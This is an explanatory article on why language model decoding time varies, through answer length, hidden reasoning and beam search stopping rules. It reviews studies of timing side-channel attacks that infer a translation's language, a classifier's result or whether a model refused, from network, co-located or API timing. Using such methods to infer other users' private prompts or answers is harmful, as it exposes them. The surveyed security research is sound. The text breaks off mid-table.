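# Variable running time in language model decoding and what it reveals to observers

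## How does a language model generate text, and where can its running time vary?

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A procedure called decoding turns the probabilities into text, and the time this takes varies from one answer to the next. Part of the variation comes from the text itself and the probabilities behind it, so someone who can time an answer but not read it may still learn something about it.

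Variation in running time does not always carry information, and a realistic observer cannot always extract the information it does carry. A busy server, for example, slows down every answer, but this slowdown carries no information about any one of them. A difference of a few microseconds may depend entirely on the text and still be too small to detect among internet delays.

### The generation loop

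A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. To get the next token, the computer runs the model once over the text so far. This run, called a forward pass, gives every token in the vocabulary a score (a "logit"), and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. If the text so far consists of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}$, the result is $\Pr(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$, the output distribution for the next position. The decoding procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the procedure picks a special stop token or the answer reaches a length limit.

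Carlini and Nasr (2024) point out in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that a language model must generate each token before it can start on the next. A 500-token answer therefore takes 500 forward passes, one after another, unless the operator uses one of the shortcuts described below.

The model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel because they all exist from the start. This opening stage, called prefill, also produces the first token of the answer. The server keeps the intermediate results in memory, so each later pass has to process only the newest token. This second stage, which generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, is called decode.

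### How the next token is chosen

The simplest rule is greedy choice, which always takes the most probable token. Most chat services draw at random instead, so that likely tokens come up often and unlikely ones seldom. Temperature, a number *T* that the operator or user sets, controls how adventurous the draw is. If $\ell_i$ is the score of token *i*, its probability becomes

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}.$$

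A vocabulary of three tokens might have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while raising it to 2 flattens them to roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy choice, which always selects the most probable token.

Drawing at random from the full vocabulary occasionally produces a token that makes no sense, so most systems first remove the improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities. Top-p sampling keeps the nucleus, which is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold *p*. In the toy example, the nucleus holds one token with a threshold of 0.5 and two with a threshold of 0.85. For a given threshold, the nucleus is smaller when the model is more confident.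 *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the two extremes with the prompts "The capital of France is", where one continuation dominates, and "The next word could be", where a great many are plausible.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how serving software such as the open-source engine vLLM implements these rules. The software applies the top-k filter, then the top-p filter, adds random noise scaled by the temperature to each remaining score, and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the same odds as drawing from the probabilities directly, and it runs faster on graphics processors.

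Beam search works on several partial texts, called hypotheses, at once. It repeatedly extends them with likely next tokens and keeps only a fixed number with the best overall scores. Its stopping rule compares finished hypotheses with unfinished ones.

### From steps to seconds

Most services stream their answers, sending tokens to the user as the model produces them. Two quantities then describe the timing. The time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending the request and receiving the first token. The inter-token latency (ITL) is the gap between one token's arrival and the next. For an answer of *N* tokens, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, write the total as

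$$\text{latency} = \text{TTFT} + \sum_{i=2}^{N} \text{ITL}_i .$$

The time to first token mostly reflects waiting in the server's queue and processing the prompt. The delay before each later token mostly reflects how fast the decoding loop runs.

Models that reason before they answer first write a long chain of intermediate tokens. If the service hides these tokens, the user must wait for all of them to be generated before seeing any of the answer, which may take several hundred rounds of the loop. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) therefore measures the time to first *visible* token separately from the time to first token. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of commercial services, reports a difference of tens of seconds between the two measures for reasoning models.

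A single round takes milliseconds. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) timed four models on Nvidia's B200, a recent data-centre processor. With standard software and one request at a time, a model with 1.7 billion parameters took 1.8 ms per token, and a model with 70 billion parameters, spread over two processors, took 14.2 ms. With 64 requests at once, the larger model took 17.8 ms per token.

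Choosing a token takes up little of the time needed to generate it. Ruiz and colleagues ran a separate benchmark with dimensions like those of the larger model, and the last layer of the forward pass and the random draw together took less than one millisecond in every configuration they tried. Ding and colleagues measured 25.43 ms per token for greedy choice, 26.13 ms for top-k and 26.34 ms for top-p, using an 8-billion-parameter model on an older A100 processor. On consumer hardware, *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) attributes 0.88 ms out of 40 ms to sampling.

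Ruiz and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which sampling took over 10% of the time per token on one processor, and 20 to 38% in systems that split the vocabulary across several processors and must collect the scores before drawing a token. Even then, sampling time gives an observer information about the text only if it varies with the token probabilities.

### Three sources of variation

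Suppose the model runs *S* more forward passes after the first token, and pass *s* takes time $d_s$ and yields $a_s$ tokens. The loop then takes a total time equal to the sum of the $d_s$, and the $a_s$ add up to the remaining *N* − 1 tokens. Running time can vary through each of these quantities.

**The number of steps** has by far the largest effect on running time. In the plain loop, each pass produces one token, so a longer answer takes proportionally more passes. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model that reasoned first wrote a median of about 1,260 tokens under heavy load, while answering the same task without reasoning took seven. At 25 ms per token, that is about half a minute compared with 175 ms. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) reports a July 2025 test of commercial services, using models from OpenAI, Google and the hosting company Together AI. The test kept the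 question fixed and varied the answer from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Response time rose with length, though with some scatter.

Within a single step, a forward pass takes longer over a long text than a short one because the model has to read more stored results. *TraceLab* (2026) estimates from logs of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that the median speed fell from about 74 tokens per second with 12,000 tokens of input to about 55 with 185,000, or from roughly 13.5 to 18 ms per token. That slowdown depends on the text's length, not its content. In some designs the work also depends on content. For example, a "mixture of depths" model learns which tokens can skip some of its layers. The time taken to choose a token can also vary with content, if it depends on the shape of the output distribution.

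Running time can vary with **the number of tokens each step yields**. Some speed-up methods get several tokens from one pass of the large model. In speculative decoding, for example, a faster model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them. These methods yield more tokens per pass when the text is easier to predict. Carlini and Nasr contrast them with older methods such as quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision. Quantization speeds up every answer alike, so it doesn't make running time any more dependent on content.

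### Who can measure the timing

A timing side channel leaks information through how long a computation takes rather than through its result. In *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022) give a simple test, which runs a function many times on each of two inputs, *p* and *q*, and compares the distributions of running times. If the distributions differ statistically, the timing leaks information about which input the function received. The test does not show whether a given observer can obtain that information, which depends on where the observer is and how many measurements they get.

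Carlini and Nasr describe the observer's task as a guessing game. A user flips a coin to decide whether to send a message that has some property, such as being about medicine, or one that does not. The observer sees only when the answer's tokens arrive and must guess the result of the flip more reliably than chance. Observers differ greatly in how much better than chance they do and how much preparation they need.

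The network observer records encrypted traffic between the user and the service. This observer could be an internet provider, someone who has broken into a router, or a person on the same wireless network. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) represents this traffic as a list of each packet's time, size and direction. The observer can't read the prompt or the answer. Streaming lets the observer learn much more, because a server that sends each piece of text as a separate message reveals the timing of the steps in the generation loop. Without streaming, the observer would learn little more than the total time.

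The co-located observer is a program running on the same machine as the model, such as a desktop application or an editor plug-in. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov et al., 2026) assumes an ordinary program without special privileges that shares a processor core with the software turning token numbers back into text. The program cannot read that software's private data or the graphics processor's memory, but it can time its own memory accesses, which become faster or slower depending on what the other software has just used in the shared cache. From these timings, it detects when each token is converted, with no network in between, and picks up traces of which part of the token table the conversion touched.

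Customers of an API (the interface through which programs send requests to a model) can time only their own requests, but they can see when they sent the prompt, when the first token arrived, and every gap after that. They can also choose the prompts and repeat them as often as they are willing to pay for. Since customers can already read their own answers, timing is useful to them for learning what the provider withholds. For example, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) uses response times to estimate how many layers and parameters a model has. An audit cited in *From Models to Services* (2026) detected prompt caches shared between customers at 7 of 17 API providers in late 2024. Such a cache shortens the time to first token when a new prompt begins like an earlier one, so this time carries information about other people's prompts, not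 about the answer.

### Load, batching and the network

All three observers have to separate the timing effects that depend on content from the many that do not. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted models, lists five influences on total response time. Only input length and output length depend on the text, while the others are queueing, the provider's batching and network delay.

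A server that uses batching runs one forward pass for many users' requests together. When a new prompt joins the batch, the pass takes longer, and every answer in progress gets its next token late. *VelServe* (2026) calls a step that overruns its time target in this way "decode jitter" and finds that such steps persist under the usual remedies. Someone observing a single answer may be unable to tell whether a step was slow because of another user's prompt or because of the text.

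Server load can easily affect response times more than the differences an observer is looking for. In *Late but Valuable*, raising the load added 48 seconds to the response time of a reasoning answer. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found a clear time difference between cached and uncached prompts at low request rates, but queueing and batching delays hid it as the rate increased. Measurements from a lightly loaded laboratory server will therefore tend to overstate what an observer could learn from a busy one. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models themselves and captured packets at the earliest point on the network path, where they found median gaps between packets of about 19 to 52 ms, depending on the model. Even under these conditions, they could not separate the time for generating tokens from the effects of serving and of packing the text into packets.

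If these delays are independent of the text and of one another, averaging *n* measurements shrinks the error by a factor of √*n*, so a hundred measurements reveal differences ten times smaller than a single one would. A customer can get those measurements by paying for repeated queries. A network observer usually sees each answer only once, although a long answer contains hundreds of gaps to average over. Averaging is less effective against delays that affect many tokens in a row, such as those during a busy hour.

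Load can even change the text. Batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers, and therefore the rounding, which occasionally changes which of two nearly equal tokens is chosen. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt under greedy choice produced 80 different outputs. Two runs of the same prompt may therefore take different amounts of time because they produced different text.

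## What does the length of an answer reveal?

Since every extra token requires another forward pass, an observer who knows how long a pass takes can estimate the token count by dividing the total time by the time per pass. What the count reveals about the text depends on why the model stopped when it did.

### Length as a stopping time

At each step, the output distribution gives some probability to the stop token. Call this probability $h_t$ at step *t*. If the service draws tokens at random, an answer that has reached step *t* ends there with probability $h_t$ and continues with probability $1-h_t$. To end at exactly step *n*, it must continue through every earlier step and then stop. For a given path through the text, the probability of this is

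$$\Pr(N=n) = h_n \prod_{t=1}^{n-1} (1-h_t).$$

Statisticians use the same formula for the lifetimes of machines and patients, and call $h_t$ the hazard. *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right.

Each $h_t$ depends on the tokens so far, and is usually close to zero in the middle of a sentence and much higher after a closing remark. The distribution of lengths for a prompt is therefore an average of the formula over all the texts the model might generate. Greedy decoding does not sample, so the answer ends at the first step where the stop token is the most probable.

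Most services also cap the length of an answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) therefore treats the recorded length as the smaller of the cap and the length at which the answer would have ended by itself. When an answer hits the cap, its running time shows only that the answer would have been at least as long as the cap.

### How much one answer can tell

Suppose an observer knows that a user asked one of two questions. The stop probability *h* is constant at 0.02 for the first question and 0.01 for the second. The average answer length is then 1/*h*, which is 50 tokens for the first and 100 for the second. At 20 ms per token, the answers take 1 and 2 seconds on average.

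The twofold difference is hard to spot in a single answer because the standard deviation of each distribution is almost as large as its mean. By 69 tokens, or about 1.4 seconds, half of the answers to the second question have finished, while a quarter of the answers to the first are still running. The two distributions share about 75% of their area. The observer's best rule is to guess the first question if the answer has 69 tokens or fewer, and the second otherwise. This rule is right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

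A short answer is only weak evidence of which question the user asked. An answer of $n$ tokens is $2 \times (0.98/0.99)^{n-1}$ times as probable under the first question as under the second, so even a one-token answer makes the first question only twice as likely. An answer of 300 tokens favours the second question by about ten to one, but only 5% of the answers to that question are that long. The observer can do better when the user repeats the question. If the user asks it ten times and the observer adds up the times, the best rule is right about 86% of the time, and with fifty repetitions about 99%.

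Real stop probabilities are not constant. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The standard deviation of answer length for a prompt was on average 1.09 times the mean, about the same as in the toy example, but the tails were longer. The 99th percentile was on average 10.8 times the median, compared with about 6.6 for a constant stop probability. An exponential distribution, the continuous version of a constant *h*, fitted only 10.7% of the prompts.

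The paper's explanation is that some paths have a very low stop probability. For example, a model that has opened a bracket in a data file will almost never stop before closing it. Suppose each path has its own constant stop probability *p*, and the density of *p* across paths is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}$ near zero. The share of answers longer than *n* tokens is the average of $(1-p)^n$ over the paths, and for large *n* this shrinks like $n^{-\alpha}$, far more slowly than an exponential.

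Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, found much less spread. They generated 16 answers per prompt with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, coding, long texts and chat. The typical distance from a prompt's median length was between 11.5% and 18.2% of that median, depending on the model and task, compared with about 100% in the toy example. Their six sample prompts still produced occasional answers two to four times the median length. The two papers use different prompts and measures of spread, which probably accounts for part of the gap. If lengths vary by only 15%, a single answer would reveal a doubling of the mean, so an observer has to measure the spread on a particular service to know how much one timing reveals.

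### Identifying the language of a translation

*Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) describes an attack that uses answer length. The models tested are now several generations old, but current services still mostly run the same decoding loop.

The observer monitors network traffic, knows what the application does, and can use it as an ordinary customer. The service does not stream its replies and handles one request at a time. The observer sees how long each reply takes and the sizes of the encrypted request and reply, which match the sizes of the unencrypted text.

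The first step is to estimate the number of tokens from the response time. On a local machine, generation time rose almost linearly with token count, with correlations of 0.987 or higher for all four open models. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, accessed over the internet, the correlation was only 0.370, so token count explained about 14% of the variation in raw response time.

Token counts differ between languages because of how developers build a vocabulary. The usual methods give common character sequences their own tokens. A language with little training text gets few such tokens, so its words break into many small pieces. With tokenizers designed mainly for English, some languages need up to 13 times as many tokens as English for comparable text. Even in multilingual models, several need 2.5 times as many. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute two quantities for each translation:

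$$\text{token density} = \frac{\text{bytes of output}}{\text{tokens of output}}, \qquad \text{length ratio} = \frac{\text{bytes of output}}{\text{bytes of input}}.$$

In the timing attack, the observer uses response time as a proxy for the number of tokens. The observer first has the service translate 1,000 known sentences into each candidate language and fits a two-dimensional distribution to each language's results. Later the observer collects up to 50 translations by one user, all between the same two languages, and looks for the candidate whose distribution is closest.

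For the remote test, a client in Ohio sent English sentences to a server in Oregon, and the researchers subtracted the network's round-trip time. The table gives the average precision, which is how often a guess of a given language was correct. Each guess used 50 translations. Chance is the precision expected from guessing evenly among the target languages.

| Model | Target languages | Chance | Exact token count | Response time |
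|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 9 | 11% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| M2M100 | 12 | 8% | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| MBart50 | 12 | 8% | 80.6% | 81.3% |

The observer did almost as well measuring time as counting tokens. But the averages combine very different results for different languages. The observer identified Chinese and Russian every time on all three models, while precision was 52% for Spanish on Tower and 34% for Portuguese on MBart50. The Romance languages were easy to confuse with one another.

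The observer's precision also depends on the number of translations observed. With Tower, it was 48% from one translation, 66% from ten and 77% from thirty. The profile did not depend much on subject matter, since precision on European Parliament speeches was still 79% after profiling on a different collection.

These figures overstate what timing contributes. The length ratio requires no timing measurements, and with Tower it averaged around 70% by itself. Token density also reached around 70%, but it too uses the size of the reply. Timing therefore added some 12 percentage points to what an observer could already learn from sizes. Zhang and colleagues did not test translation with response time alone, and they do not state which decoding method the three models used. The method matters a little because translation systems often use beam search, in which each step takes more computation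 and the stopping rule is different.

### Identifying the result of a classification

Zhang and colleagues also tested models that sort texts into two classes, such as product reviews that match their summaries and those that don't, and then explain the choice. The label takes up only a few tokens, so any difference in length has to come from the explanation. The models wrote longer explanations for one class than for the other, and which class got the longer explanations depended on the task.

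In this simpler attack, the observer uses 200 inputs with known results to fit a threshold for answer length, which rises with the length of the input. The observer then guesses the result for a new input by checking whether its answer is longer or shorter than the threshold. Each guess uses a single answer, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Results depended heavily on the examples in the developer's prompt. On 12 tasks with Google's Gemma2-9B, examples of equal length for both classes gave an average precision of 63% when their explanations were short and 67% when they were long. Examples that exaggerated the model's own tendency raised the average to about 79%, while examples that worked against it lowered the average to 55%. The paper's higher figures, such as 86.9% for GPT-4o and 93.1% for GPT-4o mini, come from five of the tasks, with examples that exaggerated the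 tendency.

The standard runs used a temperature of 0, or 0.0001 for models that did not accept 0, so decoding was effectively greedy. Raising the temperature to 0.7 barely changed precision, which went from 82.9% to 80.8% for Gemma2-9B and from 86.9% to 87.8% for GPT-4o. The gap between the classes was evidently large compared with the variation that random sampling added.

When response time replaced token counts, the result for Gemma2-9B on a local machine fell 3.5 points to 75.8%. GPT-4o was harder because OpenAI's servers varied in speed. Even without the extreme outliers, its time per token could more than double over the measurement period, while network delay varied by only about 30%. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues sent their own requests every minute from the same city and used the median time to first token and time per token to adjust the observed response time. Average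 precision over five days was 74.7%. The correction helped most on the fifth day, when it added about six points.

All these tests used equal numbers of both classes. In practice one class may be rare, which makes the same accuracy much less useful. If the observer correctly classifies 75% of the answers in each class, but only one answer in a hundred belongs to the class of interest, about 97% of the answers flagged as belonging to that class will be false alarms.

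### Later tests of the same signal

Network attacks have since moved towards finer measurements. *Whisper Leak* (2025) uses the whole sequence of packet times and sizes instead of the total time. Pouryousef and colleagues used response traffic to distinguish six kinds of prompt. Their accuracy was 37% with only the volume of the response, a rough stand-in for its length, and 55% with only timing features, compared with 17% by chance.

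The closest follow-up, *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026), places the observer on the same server as the model. The server holds several graphics processors, which are rented to different customers. One customer's model keeps part of its data in the server's main memory and writes to that memory constantly while it generates text. Another customer's program, on a different graphics processor, repeatedly reads its own block of main memory and times the reads. The reads take a few nanoseconds longer while the model is writing, so the observer can tell the length of the answer from how long the slowdown lasts.

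When the researchers fixed the lengths in advance, the estimates put the answers in almost exactly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The correlation was between 0.71 and 0.80 in the more realistic case where the model ended its own answers, although about two thirds of those answers still reached the 256-token cap.

Song and colleagues then asked whether duration reveals that a model has refused a request. This depends entirely on whether the model keeps its refusals short:

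- A small Qwen2.5 model did, and the observer could separate refusals from answers with a balanced accuracy of 95.5%. This measure averages the accuracy on refusals and the accuracy on answers, so chance is 50%.
- On a larger Qwen2.5 model the figures were 65% and 82% in two runs, and a third run failed.
- Mistral-7B refused only 2 of 22 improper requests and answered the rest at full length, so there was nothing to detect.
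- Llama-3.1-8B took 90 to 120 seconds longer to answer than to refuse, and the attack still failed in all three runs. In two of them the program could not tell where one answer ended and the next began, and in the third it did no better than chance.

The same difficulty limits the method more generally. The method worked when requests came at least a couple of seconds apart but broke down at gaps of a second or less. The signal also disappeared with a production system based on vLLM, which writes to main memory in short bursts. A busy commercial server would therefore be a poor target.

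### What hidden reasoning adds

For models that reason before they answer, response time includes the time spent generating tokens that the user never sees. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows an OpenAI request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens, which would take about 52 seconds at 20 ms each. The provider reports the token count to the customer, who pays for the tokens, so the customer learns little more from timing. A network observer doesn't see the count and can only infer it from the response time.

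A reasoning model's answer has two stopping times. In *Fuel Gauge*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the length of the reasoning as the first arrival of a special token that closes it. The visible answer then starts and runs until its own stop token. If the service streams the answer, the wait before the first visible token reflects the reasoning, and the time after that reflects the answer. Without streaming, the observer sees only the total time, which can hide a difference of 30 tokens between two explanations when the reasoning varies by hundreds.

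When a model replies directly with "yes" or "no", the length of the answer reveals almost nothing, because both words take equally long to write. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) points out that reasoning can be orders of magnitude longer than such a short answer. In that case, nearly all of the response time comes from the reasoning.

Several papers study what the number of reasoning tokens depends on. Yang and colleagues found that models from several developers reason longer on the kinds of question they more often get wrong. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that length tracks difficulty among easy questions but not consistently among hard ones, where a model may fail to respond to the added difficulty. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) relates models' reasoning effort to human response times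 on content moderation dilemmas. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares models with people item by item, after removing the effect of item length, and reports a highly significant correlation for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

All of these papers count tokens but don't time them, and a correlation across many questions doesn't show that an observer could identify a particular question. An observer who could infer a question's difficulty might still learn little about its subject, since a hard question about tax may take as long to answer as a hard question about medicine.

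The closest thing to a direct test is *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog. It examines whether customers who receive a model's reasoning in encrypted form can learn anything from its size, its token count or the time it took. It concludes that they can, but that the results are not dramatic. No published work seems to measure how well a network observer can infer a question, or a yes-or-no answer, from reasoning time alone.

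### The answer or the algorithm?

An answer's length depends on what it says and has little to do with decoding. Greedy choice and random sampling would take about the same time to write the same hundred tokens. This limits what length can reveal. If a confident model and an uncertain one write the same text in the same plain loop, an observer cannot tell them apart by their total times.

But running time depends on length only because the loop runs once per token and ends at the stop token. A diffusion language model starts with a fixed number of blank positions and fills them in over a series of passes. If the number of passes is also fixed, a short answer could take as long as a long one. The method in *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* estimates the expected length from the stop probabilities in a single pass. A system that trimmed the blank positions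 to fit this estimate would do less work for short answers, so its running time would again depend on length.

An ordinary language model repeats its basic decoding loop more times for a longer answer, so longer answers take more time even when an operator switches off optional speed-ups such as a shared cache or speculative decoding. Switching off speculative decoding may even make token counts easier to recover, since the remaining steps run at a steadier pace. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such optimisations are one reason GPT-4o's response times followed its token counts so loosely. To break the link between length and time, the operator would have to delay or pad short answers until they take as much time as long ones.

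## Why does the running time of beam search and other searches depend on the candidates they compare?

Greedy decoding and random sampling generate a single text, while a search generates several candidates, compares them and returns only one. Its running time includes the work on the discarded candidates, so two identical answers can take different amounts of time.

### Beam search step by step

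The operator sets the width *k* of a beam search, which is the number of hypotheses it keeps. The width is usually small: Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, give 3 and 5 for translation systems from Google and Facebook. The search starts from an empty text and repeats four operations:

1. The model computes the next-token probabilities for every open (unfinished) hypothesis, and the search extends each one with its likeliest next tokens.
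2. The search scores each extended text by adding up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities.
3. It keeps the *k* texts with the highest scores and drops the rest.
4. It marks any text that ends in the stop token as finished and stops extending it. Most software also sets these texts aside.

The score of a text of *n* tokens is

$$s(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

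Adding logarithms ranks the texts in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes the search as extending each hypothesis with only its *k* most likely tokens. A search of width 5 therefore compares 25 candidates per step instead of five times the vocabulary size.

Suppose a beam search has a width of 2, and the model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "A" a probability of 0.3. After "The", it gives "cat" 0.4 and "dog" 0.35. After "A", it gives "cat" 0.9. The candidates are then "A cat" with a probability of 0.27 (a score of −1.31), "The cat" with 0.24 (−1.43) and "The dog" with 0.21 (−1.56). The search keeps the first two and drops "The dog". Greedy decoding would have chosen "The" at the first step and missed "A cat", the most probable two-word text.

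A processor can run the model on all *k* hypotheses in one batch, as it can with requests from different users, so each step takes only a little longer than it would for one hypothesis. The running time of a beam search therefore depends mainly on the number of steps, which depends on its stopping rule.

### When the search stops

Different hypotheses reach the stop token at different steps. When one finishes, others may still be unfinished and may end up with better scores, so the search needs a rule for when to stop extending them.

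The quickest option is to return the first hypothesis that finishes, but this can miss a better text that is a few tokens longer. *When to Finish?* (Huang, Zhao and Ma, 2018) describes a more careful method from the translation toolkit OpenNMT that stops only when the highest-scoring hypothesis of the current step is finished.

Other programs wait for *k* finished hypotheses and return the best of them. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, found this rule in two popular libraries, Hugging Face Transformers and fairseq. Researchers often assume a different procedure, in which finished hypotheses stay in the beam, compete with unfinished ones for its *k* places, and can still drop out. That search ends when finished hypotheses fill all *k* places, which tends to take more steps. Two services that run "beam search with width 5" on the same model may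 therefore need different numbers of steps for the same sentence.

Kasai and colleagues also add a "patience factor" *p*, so that a search with beam width *k* stops after *k* × *p* finished texts. They set *p* to 2 for translation, so a search of width 5 stops after ten finished texts, and to 0.5 for summaries, so a search of width 4 stops after two. In their tests, both settings improved quality, and the extra time for translation was negligible. Under any rule of this kind, the running time depends on the last text the search waits for, which may be longer than the one it returns.

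Huang and colleagues propose stopping as soon as the best open hypothesis scores no higher than the best finished one. Each further token adds the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so a hypothesis's score can only fall or stay the same. No open hypothesis can therefore overtake the best finished one later. This guarantee covers only the hypotheses that survived in the beam, since a text that the search dropped at an early step might have scored higher.

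With a beam width of 10, this rule ended the search about three to five steps earlier than OpenNMT's. The overall speedup was barely noticeable because the sentences took many more steps than that to generate.

All of these searches also have a maximum length, in case no other condition ever applies.

### Why length normalisation breaks the exact rule

Adding up log probabilities favours short texts, because each extra token lowers the total. Many systems compensate by dividing the total by the number of tokens. The resulting average can rise as a text grows, so a hypothesis that scores lower now may still end up with the highest score.

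Suppose the best finished hypothesis has five tokens and a total score of −4.0, an average of −0.8 per token. An open hypothesis of the same length has a total of −4.5, an average of −0.9. The exact rule for raw scores would end the search here. But if the open hypothesis continues with five very predictable tokens that each score −0.1, its total becomes −5.0 over ten tokens, and its average rises to −0.5, higher than the finished hypothesis's.

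*Robust Beam Search for Encoder-Decoder Attention Based Speech Recognition without Length Bias* (Zhou, Schlüter and Ney, 2020) gives an extreme case. For a recording of the words "Glorious London", a search of width 64 returned the correct text, with a raw score of −10.55. A search of width 5,000 returned a long string that repeated "de l'oiseau" over and over. Its raw score was −111.39, but its average score per token was slightly better, at −3.28 against −3.52 for the correct text.

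Yang, Huang and Ma restore a safe stopping point by bounding the final average score of an open hypothesis. If its total score is *S* and no text may exceed *R* tokens, its final average cannot be better than *S*/*R*. The search can stop once this bound is no better than the best finished average. In the example above, with a maximum of 50 tokens, the open hypothesis would have to fall to a total of −40 before the search could stop, but at a loss of 0.5 per token it would reach the maximum length first. A tighter limit makes the bound more useful, and Yang, Huang and Ma base theirs on an output length predicted from the source sentence.

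Huang and colleagues instead add a fixed reward for each token up to an expected length, which they estimate from the length of the input. Because the total reward is capped, the search can account for the most that any text can still gain and stop without missing a higher-scoring one. The stopping time then depends on the input's length as well as on the scores.

### Time spent on texts that the user never sees

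Suppose a search uses raw scores and the exact rule, and its best finished hypothesis scores −4.0 while its best open one scores −3.5. If the open hypothesis loses 0.1 per step, the search ends after five more steps, when that hypothesis reaches −4.0. If it loses 0.6 per step, the search ends after one more step, when it reaches −4.1.

The user receives the same text in both cases unless the open hypothesis finishes before it falls that far, but at 25 ms per step, one search takes 100 ms longer than the other. The difference comes from the probabilities the model assigned to tokens in a continuation that the search then discarded. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a next token with a probability of about 90%, and a loss of 0.6 to one of about 55%.

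If the open hypothesis leads by *g* and loses *d* per step on average, the search runs for about *g*/*d* more steps. A lead of 0.5 with a loss of 0.1 per step and a lead of 2 with a loss of 0.4 both give about 5 more steps, so an observer cannot work out the scores from the total time.

Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, found a much larger effect of this kind. They forced an English-to-German system to include particular words in its translations, as a company might with its product names. No hypothesis could finish until it contained all the required words, and the search ended only when every hypothesis in the beam had finished.

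Until Post and Vilar removed very weak hypotheses, this constrained search took nearly twice as long, although the translations were about the same length. The program found good translations at the usual point but then continued to the maximum length, filling the rest of the beam with what they call "garbage". In their example, a sentence about a couple had four good translations that ended at position 14. Two other hypotheses continued to position 41, one repeating the code for a blank space and the other repeating colons. Their total scores, about −25 and −28, were too low for either to be chosen.

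Post and Vilar tried two remedies. Stopping at the first finished hypothesis solved the running-time problem but lowered translation quality. Removing every hypothesis that scored more than 20 below the best finished one also solved it. Quality was slightly better than without any removal when the translation had to include one to three words taken at random from a reference translation. The search still has to wait until the weak hypotheses finish or fall more than 20 behind, so its running time still depends on hypotheses that it discards.

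In speech recognition, the length of the recording may fix the number of search steps. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023), a survey, distinguishes searches that drop weak hypotheses once per frame of audio from those that do so once per output token. A frame-by-frame search takes as many steps as the recording has frames, whatever the speaker says. A token-by-token search needs a stopping rule, as a translation system does.

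Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of that rule on token-by-token beam search, using recordings of audiobooks. With length normalisation and a restriction on early stop tokens, the average number of steps rose from 27.0 at width 64 to 48.0 at width 5,000. With a new scoring method and stopping rule, the average was 24.2 at both widths. The new rule estimates the probability of stopping at each step from the share of the beam's probability that belongs to texts ending there. It multiplies the probabilities of not having stopped, as in the formula for answer length, and ends the search when the product is no higher than the best finished text's score. If 90% of the beam's probability ends at one step, the product falls tenfold and the search is likely to stop soon, whereas it continues for longer if the hypotheses end the sentence at different steps.

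### Searches that adjust their work to the scores

Standard beam search does about the same amount of work at every step, because it extends *k* hypotheses even when most of them are hopeless. Faster versions skip the hopeless ones, so their running time depends more closely on the probabilities.

*Best-First Beam Search* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) changes the order in which beam search extends hypotheses. The program keeps all open hypotheses in a queue and always extends the one with the highest score, whatever its length, but it extends at most *k* hypotheses of any given length. The search ends when a finished text reaches the front of the queue, because scores can only fall as hypotheses are extended, so no other hypothesis can overtake it. For raw scores, Meister and colleagues prove that the program returns the same text as standard beam search and never extends more hypotheses.

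They counted how often each method had to run the model on a hypothesis to translate a sentence from German into English:

| Beam width | Standard beam search | Best-first beam search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 115 | 93 | 19% |
| 10 | 229 | 169 | 26% |
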